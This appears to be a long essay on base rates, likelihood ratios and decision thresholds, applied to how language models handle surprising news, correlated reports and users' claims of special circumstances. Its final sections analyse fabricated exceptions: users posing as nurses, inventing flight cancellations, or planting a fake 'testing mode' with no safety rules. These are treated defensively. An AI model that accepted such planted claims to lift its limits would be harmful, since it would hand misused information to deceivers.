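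Many models also misjudge when their training data ends. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 as its cutoff, but its developer gives January 2025. A model that makes this mistake will underestimate how much has happened since, even if somebody tells it today's date.

### The chatbots that denied the news

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. According to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the free version of ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Wired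 consulted, reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

Once a model can check whether major news organisations have confirmed a sensational claim, the base rate for sensational claims in general is no longer the right one. Confirmed claims are a much narrower class, and nearly all of them are true. When reports said that U.S. forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, it was sensible for a model to be suspicious at first, because most claims that a foreign army has just seized a president are false. There was also plenty of false material about this one. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that Google's AI tools had produced some of the widely shared pictures. But a search would have shown that major news organisations had confirmed the capture.

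Wired attributed the errors to ChatGPT's training cutoff, which for this version was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this explanation. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame ChatGPT's inconsistency in deciding when to search. Marcus got a correct answer within a couple of hours and supposed that OpenAI had patched the problem, but inconsistent searching would also explain the correct answer.

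Searches take time and cost money, so the services use automatic rules to decide which questions need one. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the system devoted fewer resources to it. A broken-leg case needs more checking, because a check is most likely to change the answer when a claim strongly contradicts the model's expectations.

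Even without a search, ChatGPT had good reason not to flatly deny the event. Its training data was about sixteen months old. Something astonishing is very likely to happen in sixteen months, even though any particular astonishing event is unlikely, and users will ask about whatever does happen. ChatGPT would have done better to say that it had no record of the event and that its information ended in September 2024.

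### Tests on later news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. They asked each one 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. On the questions about the United States and Canada, turning off web search reduced accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%.

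The researchers sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 123 of them, the chatbot overrode the evidence it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. That is about 1% of all the answers in the study, so these systems seldom rejected news once they had found it. Such cases made up 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6 to 10% for the other chatbots.

However, the test was easier than Wired's question in one important way. Its prompts stated the date, and its answer options were written as if the event had happened, so a chatbot could get full marks without deciding whether to believe surprising news.

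In about a third of the errors, the chatbot found a relevant source that reported different details from those requested. Some of these were reference class mistakes. For instance, a chatbot might give a figure for crude oil alone when asked about a country's total imports. Suzgun and colleagues note that such answers are faithful to the source, which makes the errors hard for a reader to spot.

Models can't solve this by believing whatever the user says about recent events. When the researchers planted a false detail in each question, the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The same company's products had denied a true event in January and accepted invented ones in February, and the remedy in both cases was to check the claim.

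Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning may explain some of its overrides. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, the blogger asked the model who led the US Department of War. It answered correctly, but in its reasoning it treated the 2026 dates on the search results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". The blogger found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of wasted effort. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another user describes the model treating a newsletter about real 2025 events as fiction.

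A plausible explanation is that the model had learned an accurate rate for the wrong class. During training, any text dated after the model's data ends has to be a forecast, fiction or a mistake. After release, most such text is ordinary news, so what was nearly always false becomes mostly true, and nothing in the training text shows the change. Agents trained mostly in simulations can similarly learn to expect that whatever they encounter is unreal.

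### Accurate rates about people

Some people object to counting certain base rates against an individual, even when those rates are accurate and describe the right class.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in 1977. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501. A civil court normally needs only a probability above one half, but hardly anyone thinks he should lose.

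Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1986 explanation was that a court needs individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness saw the man climb the fence, his climbing caused the testimony. The attendance figures have no such connection with what he did. In the taxicab problem, the witness's report is individualised by this standard, and the 85% is merely statistical. The neglect of base rates that Bar-Hillel found may therefore be reasonable in a courtroom, but that does not make 80% the right probability.

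One difficulty with the objection is that the witness's evidence depends on statistics too. The court relies on him because he identified 80% of other cabs correctly. If 950 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid, the attendance figures would be more accurate than he is, yet many people would still prefer the witness. This suggests that the objection is about fairness rather than accuracy. A spectator who bought a ticket would still lose the case because of what the rest of the crowd did, and if courts decided cases that way, people would have little reason to buy tickets.

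Ignoring base rates can also be unfair to individuals. Bar-Hillel cites a warning about companies that give lie-detector tests to all their employees. Suppose that 10 employees in 1,000 are thieves and the test is right 90% of the time. It will identify 9 thieves and accuse 99 honest people. An employer who ignores the base rate will think each accused employee is 90% likely to be a thief, when the true probability is about 8%.

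A model can accept that a group statistic is accurate and still decline to use it when deciding how to treat a person. It should give an epidemiologist the rate of a disease in each sex as accurately as it can. But when it screens job applicants, it should look for evidence about each applicant, even if a group statistic would slightly improve its predictions.

Tests of social bias do not always distinguish between identifying who did something and estimating a probability. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ambiguous stories about people from different groups, in which "Cannot be determined" counts as correct and a stereotyped answer as an error. Three models scored between 83% and 91%. This scoring makes sense when the model must say which of two people did something, because a group's rate cannot identify the culprit, but it would be wrong if the model were asked only for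 a probability.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are consistent about such rates. The study repeated human experiments that Banaji and two colleagues had published in 2019. The first scenario described a man and a woman at an airline, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. Both models rated the man as more likely to be the pilot. After being told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, they revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Some unrelated questions followed, and then a second scenario described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a Person X who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor.

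The models then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 on whether it was fair, just, accurate and intelligent. People had given it median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every question, and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of group rate.

The charge is weaker than it looks, because in a separate experiment about a doctor and a nurse, both models almost always answered that exactly zero percent of nurses perform surgery. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, the person's sex makes no difference, and Person X is wrong. Like Professor X's broken leg, having performed surgery is a detail that should override the base rate. Even if doctors were only 50 times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery, the probability of being a doctor would be 99% for the man, given prior odds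 of 2 to 1, and 96% for the woman, given prior odds of 1 to 2.

In a pilot study, both models again rated Person X well below neutral, this time for similar claims about people who had carved a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. These ratings are harder to justify. Plenty of people do these things without being butchers, firefighters or construction workers, so the base rates still matter, and they make the man more likely to have the job. A reasonable person might also rate Person X as unfair, since that is a moral judgement, but rating Person X as inaccurate would be a mistake about the probabilities.

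## Deciding whether a detail is strong enough to override

Once a forecaster has chosen a base rate, the next decision is whether a detail of the case justifies departing from it. Five questions, taken in order, are enough for most cases:

1. Does the base rate, or some other piece of evidence, already reflect the detail?
2. How often would the detail appear if the usual outcome were coming anyway?
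3. How reliable is the report of the detail?
4. What does each kind of error cost?
5. Is a cheap check available?

The answers to questions 1 to 3 determine how much the detail should change a belief. Questions 4 and 5 are about what to do, and their answers should not change the belief. All five are easy to answer when the family doctor telephones about Professor X, but most details need more care.

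### Evidence that is already in the count

Double counting, as with the professor's age, can also happen between two pieces of evidence. Suppose a neighbour and a colleague also report the broken leg. Their reports add a lot to the doctor's if each of them saw the leg break, but nothing if both heard about it from him, because they would then have said the same thing even if he had been wrong.

Many reports fall between these extremes. When errors follow a normal distribution and any two of them have correlation ρ, k reports are worth this many independent ones:

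k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent reports. At that correlation, no number of reports is worth more than two independent ones.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether language models make this kind of allowance. They wrote 2,976 puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each gave three reports. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied how much reports from the same source shared their errors, from not at all (a dependence of 0) to completely (a dependence of 1). The prompts stated all these figures, so the correct probability for every puzzle could be calculated exactly.

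The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, how probable they make an answer that started at 50%, and how much weight Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, appeared to give them.

| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Resulting probability | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
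| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it treated three copies of one report almost like three separate reports. Larger models did far better, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol within 0.001 of the correct probability on all but one or two of the puzzles. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often just repeated the probability it had started with.

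A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, Haiku's average squared error at full dependence fell from 0.031 to 0.001. At zero dependence, however, Haiku's error rose from 0.014 to 0.043, and Opus's rose from almost zero to 0.044. If three doctors at one hospital examine the same leg separately, a rule that counts the hospital once discards two of their opinions.

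In real cases, we are seldom told exactly how much one report depends on another. When a follow-up described the dependence only in words, without the exact figures, Opus matched the fully informed answer on 319 of 998 puzzles, down from all 998. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the model had to guess the numbers. A useful test is whether the second person would have reported the same thing even if the first had been mistaken. The more likely that is, the less the second report adds.

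### How often the detail would appear anyway

A likelihood ratio compares how well a detail fits the exception with how well it fits the ordinary case, but people tend to overlook the ordinary case. Suppose a user tells a model about tiredness, headaches and poor concentration. If 90% of people with some rare disease have all three symptoms, but so do 30% of people without it, the likelihood ratio is only 3. For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, these symptoms raise the probability from 0.01% to 0.03%.

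*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) reports experiments that Tversky ran with the psychologist Dale Griffin. They told 50 students about two kinds of foreign coin. In one problem, a coin came up heads either 60% or 25% of the time, and in the other, either 60% or 50%. The students then saw 7 heads in 12 spins. That result is about 20 times as probable for a 60% coin as for a 25% coin, but only 1.2 times as probable as for a 50% coin. The correct probability that the coin was the 60% kind is therefore 95% in the first problem and 54% in the second. The students' median answers were 65% and 55%. They had judged how well 7 in 12 fitted the 60% coin and paid little attention to the alternative.

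A detail can be striking and still have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Tversky cites an experiment in which people read a pro-Castro essay and concluded that its writer supported Castro. But the writer had been told to write it, and everyone given that instruction complied, whatever their politics, so a supporter was no more likely than an opponent to produce the essay.

Uninformative details can also draw people away from a good base rate. In another of the experiments, students learned that 90% of a set of coins favoured heads and 10% favoured tails, by equal amounts. They then saw one of the coins land heads in five of ten spins. Both kinds of coin are equally likely to produce that result, so the probability that the coin favoured heads was still 90%, but the students' median estimate was 60%.

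Griffin and Tversky propose that many such errors occur because people respond too much to the *strength* of evidence and too little to its *weight*. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, as measured by the proportion of heads in a sample or the warmth of a letter of recommendation, for example. Weight is how much credence the evidence deserves, which depends on factors such as the size of the sample or the credibility of the letter's writer.

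In one experiment, researchers told 16 students that a coin landed on one side three times out of five, but not which side. With such a coin, each head multiplies the odds that it favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both have a surplus of five, so both give odds of 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The students' median estimates were 92.5% for the five spins and 60% for the 33. Across all the samples they saw, the strength of the evidence (the proportion of heads) affected their answers nearly six times as much as its weight (the number of spins), when the two should have counted equally.

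A vivid account of Professor X's accident, with the icy step, the crack of the bone and the ride to hospital, is strong evidence in the sense that it is striking, but its weight, meaning how far it can be trusted, depends on who sent it. Extra details make a story more memorable, but they raise the likelihood ratio only if true reports contain them more often than false ones do.

### How reliable the report is

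A broken leg is nearly decisive, but the sociologist has only a report of one. Legal scholars call this kind of reasoning cascaded inference. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* explains that when a witness places the defendant at the scene, the court must first judge whether the defendant was there, and only then how strongly being there suggests guilt.

The same two stages apply to Professor X. Suppose that 1 professor in 1,000 has a broken leg, that people report 99% of the true cases, and that someone with a broken leg goes to the cinema 1% of the time. Other professors go 90% of the time, as before. The *false-report rate*, f, is how often a source reports a broken leg when there isn't one, whether by mistake or by design. The probability that the leg is broken, given a report, is:

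P(broken | report) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × f)

Suppose the doctor wrongly reports a broken leg for 1 in 100,000 professors whose legs are fine. Among 100,000 professors, 100 have broken legs, and the doctor reports 99 of them, along with about one professor whose legs are fine. Professor X's leg is therefore 99% likely to be broken. Professor X has a 1% chance of going to the cinema with a broken leg and a 90% chance without one, so the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90, or about 2%.

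Suppose the same news comes from an unknown sender whose false-report rate is 1 in 100. Among 100,000 professors there are again 99 true reports, but now 999 false ones. The leg is only 9% likely to be broken, and the chance of attendance is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.91 × 0.90, or about 82%. Even if the doctor's call and the sender's message use identical words, the call lowers the forecast from 90% to 2%, while the message lowers it only to 82%.

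As a rough rule, a report of something rare is probably true only if the source falsely reports it less often than it happens. If the false-report rate were 1 in 1,000, the same as the frequency of broken legs, the chance that the leg is broken would be about even. A source that is right about almost everything can therefore still be unreliable about rare events. Senders who lie are a further problem, because they can choose whichever detail will have the most effect.

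The reliability of the report also limits how much weight even a perfect detail can carry. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken make this point about criminal trials, where some experts had testified that false positives were impossible, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. Suppose a DNA profile would match an unrelated person one time in a billion, and the laboratory wrongly reports a match one time in 1,000. The likelihood ratio of a reported match is then about 1,000, and the one-in-a-billion figure hardly affects it, because a laboratory error is so much more likely than a coincidental match.

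### What each kind of error costs

Suppose a friend has offered to take Professor X his dinner if he ever breaks a leg. If the friend goes and the leg is fine, the wasted trip counts as a loss of 1. If the leg is broken and nobody comes, the loss is 20. The friend only cares whether the leg is broken, because a healthy professor who stays in to read can make his own dinner.

Let p be the probability of the exception. Acting on it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and ignoring it is a mistake with probability p. The average costs are:

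- acting on the exception: (1 − p) × cost of a wrong override
- ignoring the exception: p × cost of a missed exception

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C(wrong) is less than p × C(missed). Solving for p gives:

p > C(wrong) / [C(wrong) + C(missed)]

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. When an exception is more likely than this, acting on it leads to a smaller average loss than ignoring it. With losses of 1 and 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The unknown sender's message makes a broken leg 9% likely, so the friend should go. The average loss is 0.91 for going and 1.8 for staying at home.

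The decision can change with how bad each error is. If both errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the friend should ignore the sender. If a wrong override were 20 times as bad as a missed exception, the threshold would be about 95%, and only the doctor's report would be strong enough. The friend doesn't need exact figures. At a probability of 9%, going is right if a missed exception is more than about ten times as bad as a wasted trip.

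Medical researchers have an equivalent rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not used it widely. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which treatment is justified as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not.

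They also warn against misusing it by counting one outcome in both the probability and the harms. Their example is a patient who has already had a blood clot and may have another. If the "disease" is the next clot, that clot is counted both in the probability of disease and as the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. They instead take the patient's tendency to clot as certain and look only at the risk of a new clot. Suppose anticoagulants cause serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevent 80% of new clots, and that a bleed is as bad as a clot. Treatment is then worthwhile if the risk of a new clot is above 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%.

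A model can make a similar mistake by treating a missed exception as unimportant because exceptions are rare. The probability p already accounts for that rarity, so when judging the harm of a miss, the model should consider only how bad the error would be if the exception were real.

Putting the harms of different mistakes on a common scale is often the hardest part. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask questions before acting, contrasts giving an answer that is too long with breaking down the wrong door. It points out that the long answer only wastes time, while the damage to the door may be irreversible, and that there is no obvious unit for comparing them. Even so, a rough ratio of the two harms is usually enough to show whether a threshold is nearer to 5% or to 95%.

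### Keeping the belief apart from the action

After reading the unknown sender's message, the friend should still expect Professor X to be at the cinema, because the probability has fallen only from 90% to 82%. But that small change is enough reason to set out with dinner, since a wasted trip would be only a minor inconvenience.

Some people find this uncomfortable and adjust the belief to match the action, telling themselves that the professor is probably hurt. That does harm when somebody else relies on the belief. If a model reports a 9% risk as 50% because the risk is serious, and the user then allows for the seriousness too, it has been counted twice. It is just as bad for a model to refuse to recommend an easy precaution because the danger is unlikely, since that ignores how serious the harm would be and how little effort the precaution takes.

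In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) took 200 cases from 20 public datasets and first asked each model for a probability from the evidence alone. In one case, a student had passed none of nine courses, and the model had to estimate the chance of dropping out. They then gave the model the same evidence in a fresh conversation, along with the costs of each error. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, support is worth giving when the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

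When the six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Their probabilities also shifted once the costs appeared, by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, although the evidence had not changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for three of the models.

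The researchers also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. Without reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. This matters because people seldom tell a model what each error would cost them. When the costs are unknown and the answer depends on them, a model should give its probability and either ask about the costs or explain how they would change the decision.

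Stronger models apply the correct probability threshold more consistently when the same decision is presented in different ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presented decisions in three equivalent ways: as a probability threshold, a pair of error costs, and a bet. One error cost 2 to 19 times as much as the other, which implies thresholds from 33% down to 5%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper shows, acted close to the correct threshold in all three presentations. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet.

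Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the best models, one stated probability held over 90% of the information about later decisions that they could extract from all the other answers combined. So asking a capable model for its probability before mentioning the stakes gives a fairly good record of what it believes. Comparing that probability with the one it gives after learning the stakes would show whether they influenced its belief.

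### When to check first

The friend could also telephone Professor X, which may be better than either going or staying at home. Suppose a call always settles the matter and carries a loss of 0.1. At a probability of 9%, the average loss is 0.91 from going and 1.8 from staying, so calling is by far the best choice.

A check isn't always worth making. If nobody has reported anything, the chance of a broken leg is 0.1%, and ignoring it leads to an average loss of 0.02, which is less than the loss from making a call. After the doctor's report, the chance is 99%, and going straight there leads to an average loss of 0.01, again less than that of a call. With these losses, telephoning is worthwhile only when the probability of a broken leg is between 0.5% and 90%.

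*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) works out the range of disease probabilities over which a medical test is worth doing. The doctor should neither test nor treat below a "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment. A test that is sometimes wrong, or that can hurt the patient, is worth doing over a narrower range than a perfect and harmless one.

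A language model can check a detail by searching the web, looking at the original document or asking the user. The check needs to be independent of the report that supplied the detail. Asking an unknown sender "Are you sure?" is a poor check, because a sender who was mistaken or lying the first time will probably give the same answer again. Treating that answer as new evidence would be double counting, since both reports come from the same source.

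*Act or Clarify?* found in experiments that people asked more clarifying questions when they were more uncertain, especially when a complete answer would have been burdensome to give. But asking a question also takes time, delays action and can make the person asking look incompetent. A model that asked users to confirm every unusual detail would be tiresome to use. It can often avoid asking by giving the usual answer and adding what the user should do if their case really is an exception.

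### Several weak details at once

The procedure is hardest to apply when no single detail is decisive but several point the same way. Suppose nobody has reported a broken leg, but the friend has noticed five things about Professor X on Friday afternoon. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Detail | If the leg is broken | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He missed the weekly seminar | 80% | 20% | 4 |
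| He has not answered email since noon | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A neighbour saw an ambulance in his street | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| A student heard that he had a fall | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| A second student heard the same | 5% | 1% | 5 |

None of these alone raises the chance of a broken leg above about 0.5%, so a friend who judged them one at a time would dismiss them all. But if they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1,500. The prior odds of 1 to 999 become 1,500 to 999, and the leg is 60% likely to be broken. The students who gave a coin 60% when the correct figure was 88% underrated the same kind of evidence, a long series of observations that each meant little.

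The friend should ask the first question in the procedure before relying on that 60%. Both students read the same message in a group chat, so the second student's report adds nothing, and the probability falls to 23%. The missed seminar and the unanswered email are also connected, because a professor who takes the afternoon off will often do both. If half of the healthy professors who miss the seminar also ignore their email, the likelihood ratio for the email, given the missed seminar, is 60/50, or 1.2, and the probability falls to 11%.

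The second question is about the ambulance. There is a nursing home in the street, and the neighbour sees an ambulance there on one afternoon in three. If the professor were injured, the chance of seeing one would rise only to about 40%, so this likelihood ratio is also 1.2. The combined ratio is now 4 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 5, or 28.8, and the chance that the leg is broken is about 3%.

That is only slightly below the friend's 5% threshold, and the probability could exceed it if the students' accounts were only partly connected. In the puzzles that Shao and colleagues wrote, a second agreeing report at a dependence of 0.3 was worth about half an independent one. Using that figure here would raise the probability to about 6%. Whether to take dinner now depends on how the two students heard the rumour, which the friend is unlikely to find out.

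The friend may also have noticed these five things because they fitted the idea of an accident. Someone who looks for signs of trouble can find a few on most days. Tversky describes a similar problem with leading questions. People who ask a stranger what he would do "to liven up a party" end up thinking he is an extrovert, because almost any sensible answer makes him sound like one. The friend should look just as hard for details that point the other way. For example, a colleague's report of seeing Professor X cycling home at five o'clock would outweigh the whole list.

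A phone call is clearly worth making whether the probability is 3% or 6%, though, so the friend can ring Professor X without first deciding how much weight to give the rumour.

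## Telling a real exception from a fabricated one

Unlike the doctor who tells the sociologist about Professor X's broken leg, many people who tell an AI model about their unusual circumstances stand to gain if it believes them. They might get a refund, an exemption from a rule, or information that the model would normally withhold. Most of them may be honest, but some will have supplied a *fabricated exception*, a false detail meant to make the model depart from its usual answer or conduct.

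Bayes' rule applies to lies as well as honest mistakes. But an honest source's false-report rate depends mainly on how careful the source is, while a self-interested source's rate also depends on what the source gains by being believed. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model about the dose of a medicine, and 1,000 of them are nurses who mention their job. If everyone gets the same answer, few people have a reason to pose as a nurse. Perhaps 50 do so anyway, and 95% of the claims are true. If the model then starts giving nurses fuller answers and people find out, 4,000 other people may make the same claim, and only 20% of the claims are true. The claim is now much weaker evidence that someone is a nurse, even though the nurses are as honest as before.

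A motive to lie does not show that a particular person is lying, since real nurses want the fuller answer too. The motive matters because it leads to more false claims, which a model has to distinguish from the true ones.

Self-interested claims also tend to lack the first of Meehl's four features, which is that anyone can check the fact. The sociologist could visit Professor X and look at the plaster cast, but a model that receives only a text message usually has no way to check the claim. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent.

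### Hume and the lottery ticket

In his 1748 essay "Of Miracles", the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. Few of the exceptions that users report are anything like miracles, but it is still right to compare how often such a thing happens with how often somebody would report it if it hadn't. Hume also wanted witnesses of undoubted integrity who had a great deal to lose if caught lying.

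Hume's rule, applied carelessly, seems to forbid belief in any sufficiently rare event. Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, objected that people sensibly believe newspaper reports of lottery results, although each result is very unlikely. Suppose a lottery has 100,000 tickets, and a newspaper prints the wrong winning number one time in 1,000. When it prints 46,213, that number is 99.9% likely to be right. The prior odds against 46,213 were enormous, but a misprint was also very unlikely to produce that number, because it could have produced any of 99,999 wrong numbers.

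If the holder of ticket 46,213 phones to say he has won, and one losing ticket holder in 1,000 would lie about this, he is only about 1% likely to be telling the truth, because the 100,000 ticket holders include one winner and about 100 losers who would claim to have won. Ticket holders make false reports no more often than the newspaper does, but the newspaper's errors are spread across all the numbers, whereas each liar names his own. Fabricated exceptions resemble the caller's claim because people tend to make up the details that would get them what they want.

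Charles Babbage replied to Hume in the 1830s that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability, provided that each tells the truth more often than not. Suppose an event has a prior probability of one in a million, and each witness is 99 times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. Three witnesses make the event about as likely as not, and a fourth raises it to 99%. But this depends on the witnesses being independent, and they may not be if one person writes to a model from four accounts or four people copy the same story from a forum.

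The philosopher of science John Earman used Bayes' rule in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) to argue that Hume had no general argument against believing in miracles on testimony. Whether testimony is enough depends on how improbable the event is, how reliable the witnesses are and whether they are independent. A model that rejects every extraordinary claim on principle makes the mistake that Earman attributes to Hume, but one that accepts whatever enough messages repeat overlooks the independence that Babbage's argument requires.

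### A check, and how it wears out

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI model to handle late cancellations. Guests normally pay a fee, but the hotel waives it if their flight was cancelled. Out of 100,000 guests, 99 truthfully report a cancelled flight and 999 invent one to avoid the fee. So about 9% of the claims are true, as with the unknown sender's report of a broken leg.

The model then starts asking for a flight number and looking it up. Honest guests pass this check 95% of the time, failing only when they mistype the number or the database lacks their flight. Only 2% of fabricators pass, by luck. That leaves 94 honest guests and 20 fabricators, so a guest who passes is about 82% likely to be telling the truth.

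After a few months, somebody explains online that airport websites list each day's cancelled flights, and 80% of the fabricators learn to pass. Now 799 fabricators pass along with the 94 honest guests, so only about 11% of the guests who pass are honest. Passing now multiplies the odds of honesty by about 1.2, down from 47.5. The hotel would not notice the change by looking at its honest guests, because they pass as often as before.

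Repeated attempts can weaken a check even if nobody discovers how it works. A fabricator with a 2% chance of passing has a 33% chance of passing at least once in twenty independent attempts. If everyone can try twenty times, nearly all 99 honest guests get through, but so do about 332 fabricators, and only 23% of the guests who pass are honest. A model that starts every conversation afresh can't tell a twentieth attempt from a first, so the company running the service has to keep count.

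### Which signs discriminate

The flight number stopped helping to identify honest guests once lying guests could supply one just as easily. Any sign is useful only while it is harder for liars to produce than for honest people. The table applies this test to the hotel's guests.

| Sign | What an honest guest has to do | What a fabricator has to do | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline confirms the guest's booking and its cancellation | Give permission | Deceive the airline | Yes |
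| A public record shows the cancelled flight | Give the number | Find a real cancellation and borrow it | Until people learn to borrow one |
| Other facts fit, such as a new booking for the next day | Report what happened | Invent each fact and keep them all consistent | Often |
| The story is vivid and detailed | Remember it | Make it up, or have a language model write it | Hardly |
| The message is urgent | Be in a hurry | Claim to be in a hurry | Hardly |
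| The message is fluent and confident | Write well while tired or upset | Write well at leisure | Hardly, and it may mislead |

The most reliable evidence of a real exception comes through a channel that the claimant does not control. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the application labels each message as coming from OpenAI, the developer or the user, and a user can't change this label by typing. A statement from a hospital's developer that all users of its system are clinicians is therefore better evidence than the same statement from a user. Text that a user quotes has no authority by default, so a quoted sentence that purports to come from the hospital is still only the user's claim.

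The reliability of such a channel depends on who has access to it. Anyone can sign up as a developer and describe users in whatever way gets the desired answer. One of OpenAI's examples has a message in the company's own channel announcing a special testing mode in which no safety rules apply. Even then, the model should refuse a request that its fixed rules prohibit.

Facts that a claim predicts are most useful if the claimant doesn't know in advance which ones the model will ask about. If a predicted fact is missing, that is evidence against the claim. While the flight-number check still works, fabricators fail it about twenty times as often as honest guests do, so failing it lowers the odds that a guest is honest by a factor of about twenty.

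Detail is somewhat weaker evidence than it used to be, because a long, consistent story once took effort to compose and a language model can now write one in seconds. Urgency has a further weakness as evidence, since a fabricator benefits if it leads the model judging the case to skip the check.

### One reply for everyone who sends the message

If an honest person and a dishonest one send the same message in the same circumstances, the model can't tell them apart, so it can't deliberately give the honest one a better answer. Its reply is in effect a rule for everyone who might send that message, so it makes sense to choose the rule with the best results across all of them.

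Suppose that wrongly waiving a fee costs 1, and that wrongly charging a guest whose flight was cancelled costs 5. The totals for the hotel's 1,098 claimants, leaving out the small cost of each check, are:

| Rule | Honest guests charged | Fabricators let off | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everyone | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| Believe no one | 99 | 0 | 495 |
| Believe those who pass the check, at first | 5 | 20 | 45 |
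| Believe those who pass the check, after the trick spreads | 5 | 799 | 824 |

The check is by far the best rule while it works. After the trick spreads, the hotel would do better to charge everyone, including guests who pass. A guest who passes is then only 11% likely to be honest, which is below the decision threshold of 1/6, or about 17%, for these costs. The table makes believing everyone look better than it is, because it holds the number of fabricators at 999. Once guests discover that the hotel takes their word, more of them will falsely report cancelled flights.

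Different stakes can justify different rules for the same mix of senders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because they can do little harm with the answer.

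An honest guest can fairly object that he pays the fee because strangers lied, which is also the rodeo spectator's complaint. The totals don't resolve this objection, but they do give the hotel a reason to pay for a better check, such as confirmation from the airline, so that it can judge his case individually.

### Replies between yes and no

A model seldom has to choose between accepting a claim completely and rejecting it. The mildest alternative is a conditional answer. The hotel's model can explain that guests with cancelled flights owe nothing and describe how to apply. The hotel loses nothing by this if the guest is lying. Conditional answers also suit claims that would hurt only the claimant if they were false. When someone reports a penicillin allergy, a model can say what people with that allergy should avoid without first verifying the allergy.

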